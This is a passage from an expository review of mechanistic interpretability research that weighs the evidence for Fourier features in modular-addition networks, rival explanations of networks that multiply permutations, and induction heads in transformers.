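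Gromov then trained networks of this kind and found periodic weights whose phases nearly obeyed the rule. The networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula requires, because training can find phases that cancel better than random ones. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar agreement for sums of four numbers.

The algebra works only for squaring activations, and most networks use ReLU. Gromov had no proof for ReLU but showed by experiment that the same weights work if there are enough neurons. For addition modulo 97, Swaroop (2026) reports in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* that weights built this way with 128 neurons were 99.97% accurate with squaring and 74.8% accurate with ReLU. With 512 neurons, accuracy with ReLU rose to 99.99%.

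So Fourier weights are enough to solve the task, but that doesn't explain why training would produce them rather than other weights that also give the right answers.

### The largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason why networks learn Fourier features in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. A network's margin is the amount by which the right answer outscores the best wrong one, on the pair of inputs where this gap is smallest. Larger weights increase the margin without making the network any better, so to compare networks fairly, we hold the total size of their weights fixed. Training often penalizes large weights. By an existing theorem, as this penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks that do best on the training objective approach the largest possible margin.

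Morwani and colleagues worked out what maximum-margin networks look like for modular addition with a prime modulus p. They assumed a single layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring neurons, trained on every pair of inputs. They also used an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. Under these assumptions, every neuron has the form of Gromov's solution, and every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in the network.

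A neuron contributes more to the margin when it uses a single frequency. At each frequency, its average contribution is proportional to the product of that frequency's strengths in its weights for a, b and c. The squares of all these strengths, across all frequencies, can add up to no more than a fixed limit, say 1. If the neuron uses one frequency, with equal strengths, each strength is 1/√3 and the product is 0.192. If it uses two frequencies equally, each strength is 1/√6 and the two products add up to only 0.136.

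This result covers all possible weights, so it derives the waves rather than assuming them. Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that is always right and has no dominant frequencies, which shows that right answers alone don't require waves. The network is essentially a lookup table, with two neurons for every pair of inputs. For their modulus of 71, this table needs 10,082 neurons, and their trained networks had 500. Training could not have found this particular alternative, so its absence is little evidence about which solutions training favors.

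The theorem describes the best possible networks and doesn't show that gradient descent reaches them. It also assumes training on every pair, so it can't explain how a network generalises from 30% of them. In the experiments, squaring neurons ended with almost all their energy (squared strength) at one frequency, as predicted, while ReLU neurons, trained with the usual penalty, had about 90%. The theorem doesn't cover the best-known example, the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, which relied on three to five of the 56 frequencies available modulo 113. Their results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but anyone who had used it to predict those frequencies would have been badly wrong.

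The shape of the waves also depends on the activation function. Swaroop trained ReLU networks with 256 neurons from 15 seeds. In most neurons, the input weights were close to a square wave, jumping between a high value and a low one with intermediate values only near the jumps. About 81% of a square wave's energy is at its main frequency, so a researcher who recorded only that frequency would overlook the difference from a sine wave. Gromov's phase rule still held almost perfectly, so the theory of squaring networks gives the right phases for these ReLU networks but the wrong wave shape. With 128 neurons, square-wave input weights raised the accuracy of the constructed network from 74.8% to 79.7% when it used ReLU, but lowered it when it used squaring.

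### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, followed the weights during training. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For squaring neurons with very small starting weights, He and colleagues showed that each frequency in each neuron develops almost independently of the others. In their networks a and b share the same weights, so the phase rule becomes φ₃ = 2φ, and the misalignment of a frequency is

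D = 2φ − φ₃

The frequency grows at a rate proportional to cos D, while D moves towards zero at a rate proportional to sin D. Growth also speeds up as the frequency gets stronger, so a small early lead becomes a large one. The frequency that comes to dominate the neuron is usually one that started strong and well aligned. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism. It explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency, and why networks trained from different seeds can learn different frequencies.

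Their analysis also predicts that if a squaring network has an even spread of frequencies and phases, its scores will have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the main peak is at 13 and the false ones are at 20 and 6.

To check that squaring was a fair stand-in for ReLU, He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then swapped in other functions without retraining. With squaring or absolute values, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. Cosines fitted this network's weights almost perfectly, whereas Swaroop had found square waves. He and colleagues used a smaller modulus than Swaroop, trained on every pair and gave both inputs the same weights. It isn't clear which of these differences matters.

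### Does Fourier analysis presuppose its answer?

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that He and colleagues begin by breaking the weights down into waves, which presupposes that waves are relevant to the task. Wang and Yao's team starts from the training data instead.

For each value of a, they make a table of how often each b occurs with each answer c. In modular addition, c is always b moved along by a places, so the table simply describes a shift. While the weights are small, these tables determine the main terms in the equations for how the weights change. The next step is to look for patterns that every shift leaves unchanged apart from multiplying them by a (complex) number. Solving for these patterns gives the Fourier waves. In terms of these waves, the equations separate into a small group for each frequency. If u, v and o are the strengths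 of a frequency in the weights for a, b and c, and their phases are aligned, then roughly

rate of change of u = C × v × o − λ × u

with matching equations for v and o. Here C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. A frequency that starts too weak shrinks away before the product v × o can make it grow.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on another task, XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so that 5 XOR 3 (101 and 011) is 110, or 6. Here the tables share a different set of patterns, called Hadamard patterns, which switch between one positive and one negative value. In networks trained on XOR for the numbers 0 to 63, the neurons that grew concentrated on single Hadamard patterns, as predicted. The method succeeded, but the same prediction could have been made earlier. The numbers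 0 to 63 under XOR form what mathematicians call a group, and *A Toy Model of Universality* had reported in 2023 that networks trained on groups use patterns from group theory.

A more demanding test was to predict which frequency would dominate each neuron. Wang and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons on addition modulo 7 and compared the results with predictions from their simplified equations, using the same starting weights. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. That is far better than chance, but the sample was small (about 23 of 25 neurons) and there were only three possible frequencies.

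The derivation also relies on the activation function being curved at zero. Tanh isn't, and the tanh networks that Wang and colleagues trained generalised poorly. But in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026), four-layer tanh networks trained on addition modulo 97 generalised in 5 out of 10 runs. This shows that the theory can't simply be carried over to deeper networks. It doesn't refute the derivation, because those networks had adjustable offsets, which can move a neuron's input away from zero to where tanh is curved.

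The objection to He and colleagues is right about their explanation, which covers why one frequency beats another but not why frequencies are the right things to compare. It is a much weaker criticism of the evidence for Fourier features. Any list of weights can be rewritten as waves without losing information, so the rewriting requires no assumptions about the weights, and it can easily fail to reveal Fourier features. Swaroop divided the strength of each neuron's main frequency by the average strength of all its frequencies. Random weights typically score 2 to 3 on this measure, and most trained neurons scored above 7.5.

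Researchers can also find the circles without using waves. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and ignores the order of the numbers. Along the two main directions, the embeddings formed an approximate circle. Hwang and Park's explanation is less convincing. They argue that a network has to learn that addition is commutative and associative, and that these properties force its embeddings onto a closed curve. But XOR has both properties too, and its natural patterns aren't circles. Their proof also assumes that the numbers lie along a continuous one-dimensional loop, which is most of what they set out to show.

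A Fourier analysis can mislead. When Swaroop gave networks wrong answers for 30% of the training pairs, they scored only 0.40% on new pairs. Swaroop then read off each neuron's main frequency and phases and rebuilt the weights as ideal waves, which raised accuracy to 95.8%. The frequencies and phases came from the trained weights, so the networks had learned something about addition. But a researcher who looked only at the cleaned-up waves could have credited these networks with an algorithm they couldn't carry out.

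### Multiplication in a different order

Multiplication modulo a prime is another task on which to test whether Fourier features can be predicted. Gromov found no formula for it in 2023, although networks could learn it. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* later reported that transformers trained on multiplication used all frequencies, without the sparse pattern seen in addition.

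In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that earlier analyses put the numbers in the wrong order. In multiplication modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their logarithms, 2 and 3, to get 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If we list the numbers by logarithm, multiplication modulo 7 becomes addition modulo 6, so we would expect waves in the logarithm of a. These look like noise when we plot them against a itself, because taking logarithms scrambles the order.

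Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, using Nanda and colleagues' design and settings for addition. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding's energy was spread almost evenly over all frequencies. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 when a single frequency dominates, was 0.07. With the numbers ordered by discrete logarithm, it was 0.58, and four frequencies stood out. The number of neurons with more than 85% of their energy at one frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512. Nguyen found sparse patterns for ten primes, and for about 80% of seeds modulo 113. He calls the mechanism universal, but doesn't report what happened with the other 20% of seeds.

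Nguyen's only choice in ordering the 112 numbers was which number's powers to use, because number theory fixes the rest. Several numbers work modulo 113, including 3, and a different choice relabels the frequencies without changing how many there are. This restriction matters because an analyst who was free to choose any order could make any single list of random weights look like a wave by sorting it.

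The result explained a known puzzle. Nobody seems to have published a prediction of the sparse pattern before looking for one, although the necessary ideas were available. Nguyen notes that the formula for multiplication in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* already contained discrete logarithms, and the group theory that covers XOR also covers multiplication. Because the theory determined the order and could have failed on the new networks, the sparse pattern is nearly as good as a successful prediction. The claim that the transformer uses a Clock has weaker support. Nguyen's measurements show waves and neurons tuned to them, but we would also expect these from Pizza, and the paper reports none of the tests that could distinguish the two.

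### Other learning rules and architectures

If Fourier features come from the task, they should survive changes to the training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested this with networks that added modulo 31 and had two layers of 256 neurons. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger corrections to their weights than others, and those that receive small ones end up with tiny output weights. Sager and colleagues rescaled the corrections to be equally large for all neurons in the first layer, and also tried a range of other learning rules.

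They measured how widely each network spread the work by an effective number of neurons. If s is the size of a neuron's output weights, then

effective number = (sum of all s)² ÷ (sum of all s²)

If 100 neurons have equal output weights and the rest have zero weight, the effective number of neurons is 100. Equalising the corrections raised this number from about 154 to 254 out of 256, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The effective number also rose, by slightly less, when measured by removing each neuron and recording the effect on the right answer's score. On that measure it went from roughly 108 to 205.

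Every rule that led to grokking also led to a Fourier-based computation. For both the ordinary and the equalised network, a trigonometric formula fitted to the scores classified every held-out pair correctly. The comparison left out rules under which networks only memorised the training pairs. That is reasonable, since those networks hadn't learned to add, but it means the result applies only to networks that generalise. Finding Fourier features in another small network that has learned modular addition should no longer surprise us much. The theories are much less useful for predicting how many neurons or frequencies the network will use.

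Architecture seems to affect the number of frequencies. Manir and Rupa measured how much of the embedding's Fourier energy was in its five strongest frequencies, for three networks that had learned to add modulo 97:

| Network | Energy in the top five | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.5% | 0, 16, 29, 32, 34 |
| No attention, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 74.7% | 6, 12, 21, 37, 46 |
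| No attention, ReLU | 75.6% | 6, 7, 11, 16, 21 |

An even spread would put about 10% in any five frequencies, and all three networks are well above that. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention makes the representation sparser. But they analysed one seed per network, and the transformer had a different optimiser and much stronger weight decay, so the difference could come from seed variation, the optimiser or the weight decay. One of the transformer's five frequencies is 0, a constant that carries no information about the input.

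They also take the two frequencies that the networks without attention share, 6 and 21, as a sign of a common solution. Two random sets of five would share at least two frequencies about 8% of the time, so the overlap could be a coincidence. Even if it isn't, it means little, because when the modulus is prime, relabelling the inputs can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. The frequencies two networks use therefore don't show whether they run the same algorithm.

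## Multiplying permutations: three explanations of the same networks

A researcher who has worked out how networks add on a dial will naturally expect them to handle related tasks the same way. Three teams tested this on the task of combining permutations, using small networks of the same design, and reached three different explanations. This is close to a controlled experiment on interpreters, because the task and architecture stayed the same while the interpreters changed. However, each team trained its own networks, and the later teams had read the earlier papers.

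### Permutations, groups and representations

A permutation is a way of rearranging things. If three books stand in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB, so order matters, unlike in addition. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and ab means doing b first and then a. Five objects have 120 permutations, so a network that multiplies them has to learn a table of 14,400 products.

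A group is a set of operations that includes doing nothing, an operation to undo each member, and the result of combining any two members. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The permutations of five objects form the group S5, and the 720 permutations of six objects form S6.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. In S5, the 24 permutations that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup, because combining any two of them doesn't move it either. Combining every member of a subgroup with the same permutation gives a coset. The 24 permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1 are a coset, and there is one such coset for each of the five places where the object can end up.

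A representation assigns a matrix to every member of a group, so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the members. For S5, we can use a five-by-five matrix with a 1 in row i, column j if the permutation moves the object in place j to place i, and a 0 otherwise. This representation splits into a trivial part, which is the same for every permutation, and a four-dimensional part called the standard representation. The sign representation assigns +1 to a permutation produced by an even number of swaps and −1 to one produced by an odd number. Representations that can't be split are called irreducible, and S5 has seven.

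### From angles to matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the Clock to other groups. (Chan and Nanda had also worked on the first modular-addition report.) We can write a rotation as a matrix of sines and cosines, and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles, so the Clock's trigonometry is a special case of matrix multiplication. In their general algorithm, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by

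trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the formula gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)).

The idea for the algorithm seems to have come from theory, before anyone looked inside a network. According to the acknowledgements, the project began with a conversation at a party, and the core of the algorithm is due to Sam Marks. The team knew of no earlier description of the algorithm, although the mathematics is standard.

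They then examined one network trained on S5, mostly with tests like those for modular addition, and offered four lines of evidence. The traces for the standard and sign representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embedding weights used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, which matches the 16 entries of a four-by-four matrix plus one for the sign. The researchers could recover the entries of ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing, while removing ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

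The explanation was weakest on the multiplication step. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11.3% of the variance, compared with 39.6% for ρ(a) and 37.1% for ρ(b). Chughtai and colleagues showed how the neurons multiply signs, which is easy because there are only four cases. They expected the neurons to multiply larger matrices in a similar way but didn't show it.

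### A neuron that checks one move

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this set-up and also began by looking at representations. Then they plotted a single neuron's values before ReLU and found that they were nearly constant on each coset of a subgroup. Almost every other neuron had the same property.

One of their examples is a neuron that checks whether the product ab moves the object in place 5 to place 1. We can describe it by giving places 1 to 5 the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron subtracts the number of the place to which b moves the object in place 5, and adds the number of the place from which a moves an object to place 1.

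Suppose b moves the object from place 5 to place 2, and a then moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1. The neuron gets 2 − 2 = 0, and the object has gone from place 5 to place 1. If a instead leaves the object in place 1 where it is, the neuron gets 4 − 2 = 2. The total is zero only when the place b moves the object to matches the place a moves to place 1.

There are 25 combinations of places. Five give zero, ten give a positive total and ten give a negative one, which ReLU turns into zero. Whenever the neuron is active, the product does not move the object from place 5 to place 1, and the neuron's output weights lower the scores of answers that do. When the neuron is inactive, the total could be either zero or negative, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect the ten negative cases. With one check for every starting place and destination, 25 in all, the network can identify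 any permutation.

This explanation shares a lot with the matrix multiplication one, though the two look very different. The five-by-five table for ab has a 1 in row 1, column 5 exactly when ab belongs to the coset that this neuron checks. The trace of the table for abc⁻¹ counts the objects that ab and c send to the same place, which is five for the right answer and at most three for a wrong one. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce logits that follow the trace, without multiplying any matrices.

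Stander and colleagues used an argument of this kind to reinterpret the evidence from the logits, and found that the ablations fitted both explanations. They saw weights concentrated on particular representations, but attributed this to the cosets. They found no sign of a lookup table of matrices or of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. The entries of ρ(ab) that the earlier team recovered from the neurons can't show which explanation is right, because the cosets containing the product are enough to determine every entry.

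### What a search through subgroups finds by chance

To test for cosets, Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For each neuron they searched for the subgroup with the lowest value of

C = (sum of the variances within each coset) ÷ (variance over the whole group)

More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. But S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, so there were many chances to find a low score.

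If a neuron's values were random, they would vary about as much within each coset as in the whole group. C would then be close to the number of cosets, which is at least 2 for any subgroup smaller than the group itself, and even 1,455 attempts would almost never produce a C below 1. The subgroup containing only "do nothing" has to be left out because its C is always 0.

Random values are too easy a comparison, though, because both teams agreed that the neurons follow representations. A simple neuron that follows the standard representation has two numbers for each place, one as a starting point and one as a destination. For each object, it multiplies the number for where the object starts by the number for where it ends up, then adds the five products. If the numbers are arbitrary, two of the five starting numbers will usually be close together. Swapping the objects in those two places then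 hardly changes the result, so the two-element subgroup containing that swap will usually score below 1. The 99.2% is therefore weak evidence for cosets specifically. The tiny scores are much better evidence, because arbitrary numbers would give a C below 0.000001 well under 1% of the time.

The neurons with low scores also helped compute the product of the permutations. In the median S5 network, 24 of 128 neurons scored above 0.00001, and removing neurons above that threshold left median accuracy at 100%.

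### Interventions that a different algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues then altered the networks in ways that should matter if the coset explanation is right. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value had the most striking effect, reducing the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. A coset neuron needs to distinguish zero from everything else, which the absolute value does perfectly, while ReLU turns negative values into zero. The team considered this improvement very strange and not something they would expect if the networks were multiplying matrices.

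Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on 128 networks that added modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks can't be using cosets.

| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Addition mod 53: accuracy | Addition mod 53: loss |
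|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

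The effects went in the same direction in both groups. Wu and colleagues explain the absolute value result by writing ReLU(x) as half of x plus half of |x|. When the network adds up its neurons, the x parts cancel, so replacing ReLU with |x| roughly doubles every score. If the network is already right, this makes it more confident and roughly squares a loss as small as the one on S5.

The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation but didn't. They still hardly raise the probability that the S5 networks use cosets, because a network that couldn't be using cosets also passed them.

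### How the neurons fit together

The third explanation, by Wu and colleagues, combines the other two and adds what both left out. Each representation rearranges the points within certain sets. For the standard representation of S4, one such set is the four corners of a tetrahedron, and every permutation of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners. S5 has an equivalent set of five points in four dimensions. In Wu and colleagues' circuit, each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, which for S5 is effectively a starting place and a destination.

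Stander and colleagues required only that matching places cancel. In the new account, all the neurons in a circuit also use the same five numbers (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example), and each of the 25 pairs has a neuron, or several that add up to one. The network can then score a candidate answer by adding up penalties. For each object, it takes the two places' numbers as before, subtracts one from the other, and counts any positive difference as a penalty.

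The right answer gets no penalties, because all five differences are zero. For a wrong answer, some differences are not zero, but the five still add up to zero, so at least one must be positive. ReLU discards the negative differences, but the positive ones are enough to make the wrong answer score lower than the right one. For example, if a wrong answer exchanges the destinations of two objects, the differences might be 2 and −2. ReLU discards the −2, and the 2 remains as a penalty.

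The account also explains why, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have four dimensions. The smallest set of points for the standard representation has 5 members, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The smallest set for the other has 10, so its circuit needs 100. Each of the 50 networks had 128 neurons, and none learned the six-dimensional representation, which would need 400. But some learned one of the two five-dimensional representations, which would need 144, so they can't have had the complete circuit for it.

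### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). We can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. If we understand how it works, we should be able to prove nearly the same thing with less computation. The proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible, so a poor explanation gives a low guaranteed accuracy.

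Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used what each part of the network does took about 2²⁵ operations, around four million times fewer, and guaranteed 95.3%. Shorter proofs guaranteed 70% or less. The main obstacle was small unexplained errors, because a proof that assumes the worst case for each one may guarantee nothing useful, even if the errors do little harm in practice.

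For permutations, the proof starts with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Its scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer, so running it on one pair of inputs shows by how much the right answer wins on every pair. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. Wherever the winning margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right too.

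The guarantee can never exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, which removes one opportunity for confirmation bias. Wu and colleagues ran their automatic procedure for labelling neurons several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. With most metrics that would be cherry-picking, but here it can't overstate the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging interpretability research, notes that the method can test explanations from any source.

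On 100 networks trained on S5, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, not counting the time spent finding the explanation, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The coset explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network, and the matrix explanation, which doesn't specify how the neurons multiply, gave no useful guarantee either.

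The zero for cosets is weaker evidence against that explanation than it looks. A high guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a low one may only show that the proof was clumsy. Wu and colleagues had to turn a rival team's informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Someone more committed to the coset explanation might have found a better proof.

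### The networks without a guarantee

Nearly all the guarantees were either close to 100% or zero. Wu and colleagues found that 45% of the networks departed from their explanation in one of two ways. In some, the neurons in a circuit didn't share the same numbers. These networks had larger weights and higher losses, so training may have stopped at an inferior solution. In others, some of the pairs had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as the networks Yip and colleagues studied approximate an area. About 10% of the networks had neither fault but still got a guarantee below 95%.

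All these networks multiply permutations almost perfectly, but nobody has fully explained how the 45% do it. The proportion was 48% for S4 and 78% for A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. Yet every S5 network that Wu and colleagues examined had the features the two earlier teams had reported, with neurons that followed a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. So we can't tell from those features whether a network uses the complete circuit.

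### What carried over from modular addition

As expected, all three teams found that the networks use representations, and theory now supports this. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended their analysis of modular addition to every finite group. They proved that, during the stage of training when features form, each neuron almost certainly settles on a single irreducible representation (or a matching pair, if it involves complex numbers). The proof assumes neurons that square their inputs and training on the full table, so it doesn't directly cover the ReLU networks here. It also doesn't involve cosets.

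The expectation that networks would multiply matrices did much worse. Multiplication was already the step with the least support in modular addition. Extending the algorithm to permutations didn't fill this gap, because the tests that came with it measured things that a coset circuit would also produce. Chughtai and colleagues had a hint of the alternative. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the points formed clusters that matched the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. They weren't sure the clusters meant anything, because the subgroup varied between runs and the plotting method has a random element, so they left the result in an appendix.

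Borrowing from an earlier task can also work well. Wu and colleagues guessed how each neuron's output weights depend on its input weights by analogy with the circuit that Yip and colleagues had found in modular addition. They then checked the guess against each neuron's weights, a test it could easily have failed, and it held. The matrix algorithm was an equally specific account of what happens inside the neurons, but it was tested mainly through quantities that any network with the right answers would probably contain.

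## Induction heads: copying what followed last time

Networks trained only to add numbers or multiply permutations are convenient to study, but people don't use networks like these. In models trained on ordinary text, the best-known match with a human-designed algorithm involves a simpler procedure. An attention head called an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again.

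Induction heads became famous because they might explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to improve its predictions by using the text it is given, without any change to its weights. That explanation combines three claims, from weakest to strongest. The first is that language models contain induction heads. The second is that when a model repeats something from earlier in a text, these heads do the copying, in the way researchers describe. The third is that they account for most in-context learning.

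### How two heads complete a name

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure in a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model might read "Dursley" as three tokens: D, urs and ley. If a text has mentioned Mr Dursley and has now reached "Mrs Durs", the next token should be ley.

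At the current position, each head computes a list of numbers called a query, and compares it with another list, called a key, at every earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head pays to that position, and the more information it copies from there. Completing the name takes two steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" copies information from each token to the next one. The activations at the first ley now also record that the token before it was urs.
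2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, the second urs, and its keys from the recorded predecessors. The best match is at the first ley, so the head copies ley into the prediction.

Each key carries information about the previous token, so matching the current token against the keys finds the token that followed it last time. A single head couldn't do this, because in the first layer nothing at "ley" shows which token came before it. One-layer models therefore copy more crudely. In one of them, 10 of the 12 heads copied tokens that had already appeared, relying on learned statistics about which tokens tend to follow which.

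Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of a second method in GPT-2 that produces the same behaviour. The earlier head, working at the second urs, finds the first urs and copies its position, say 40. The later head then attends to the next position, 41, which holds ley. The term "induction head" therefore describes a behaviour that at least two procedures can produce.

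### A loose match with older methods

The behaviour resembles two methods older than transformers, n-gram models and longest-match prediction. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, by counting what usually followed them. A bigram model (n = 2) uses only the current token. An induction head is like a bigram model that counts within the text it is reading instead of in its training data. Longest-match prediction finds the longest run of the most recent tokens that also appeared earlier, and predicts whatever came next there. File-compression programs exploit repetition in a similar way.

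Suppose our text also contains "nursery", which the model reads as n, urs and ery. After "Mrs Durs", a bigram counter would give some weight to both ley and ery, because each has followed urs. A longest-match predictor would choose ley, because D and urs both match. Induction heads can fall between the two. Elhage and colleagues found that some models also develop a first-layer head that attends further back than the previous token, presumably so that later heads can match more than one token. In larger models, some heads also match tokens that are similar but not identical.

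This flexibility makes it easy to find a resemblance to some older method. But Elhage and colleagues don't seem to have started from one. They noticed that several second-layer heads depended strongly on one first-layer head, and then worked out why. That makes confirmation bias less of a concern here than for matrix multiplication in the permutation networks, where the researchers started from the algorithm.

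### A task that calls for counting

The match with n-gram prediction is much closer in a task designed to require it. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman, Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings built from two or three distinct symbols. Each string was a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next symbol depended only on the current one. These probabilities were chosen at random for each string, so a network couldn't store them in its weights and had to estimate them from the string.

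If the current symbol has already had N successors, and c of them were a particular symbol, then the best estimate of the chance that this symbol comes next is

(c + 1) / (N + k)

where k is the number of different symbols. For example, if there are three symbols and B has followed A on three occasions out of five, the chance of another B after A is 4/8, or 50%.

Edelman and colleagues hand-wrote weights that let a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, compute these counts. They then trained two-layer transformers from random weights. By the end of training, the first layer attended to the previous token and the second attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, as in the hand-written solution. The trained models' predictions were close to the best possible, which one-layer transformers never achieved.

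The networks went through three stages. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the overall frequency of each symbol in the string, and finally, quite suddenly, switched to counting successors. The middle stage seems to have delayed the last one, since networks learned to count successors sooner when they trained on strings in which the overall frequencies didn't help with prediction.

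The researchers' equations for a simplified network showed that, partway through training, the first layer should start to favour looking back an odd number of tokens, although only looking back by one is useful. They found the same pattern in real transformers. This is especially good evidence that they understood how these heads form, because nobody looking for a familiar algorithm would have expected it.

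The proof that training can reach the solution covers only the simplified network, and it assumes that training switches to specially chosen examples after the first step. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data and didn't test what happens when the chains come from a different distribution. Counting is also the only good way to do the task, whereas a model reading ordinary text can often rely on facts and phrases stored in its weights. Still, we should expect induction heads to appear in language models, because ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases and a transformer needs only two layers to exploit them.

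### Choosing heads by their copying score

To find induction heads in a language model, researchers usually show it a string of random tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the current one the first time. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used strings of 50 tokens and averaged each head's score over 1,000 strings. Random tokens are useful because the model can't have memorised which one will follow another, whereas in English text a head might predict "ley" after "urs" from memory.

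An obvious objection to this method is that induction heads respond to repeated text in this way by definition, because we choose and name them for doing so. Yin and Steinhardt counted the top 2% of heads in each model as its induction heads, so every model was bound to have some.

The score also doesn't show what a head mainly does in ordinary text. In a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), Olsson and colleagues found a head that helped translate between English, French and German. It scored 0.85 for attending to the right place in repeated random text but only 0.20 for copying what was there. They saw such heads as evidence that induction can be abstract, but it would be just as reasonable to call this one a translation head that also responds to repetition.

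Elhage and colleagues considered a similar objection to their own work. They had selected heads that were strongly connected to an earlier head, then used that same connection as evidence. They answered that a strong connection could have done anything, but the weights of every selected head favoured matching identical tokens and copying them.

High scores aren't guaranteed either. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never formed in ordinary one-layer models but formed in all the deeper ones, within a short period early in training. So we can safely say that induction heads exist, if we mean only that some heads behave this way when text repeats.

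### What the heads read

A head could score highly without following the two steps described above. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test explanations of this kind. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some activations don't matter. The researchers replace those activations with ones from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should be just as good as before.

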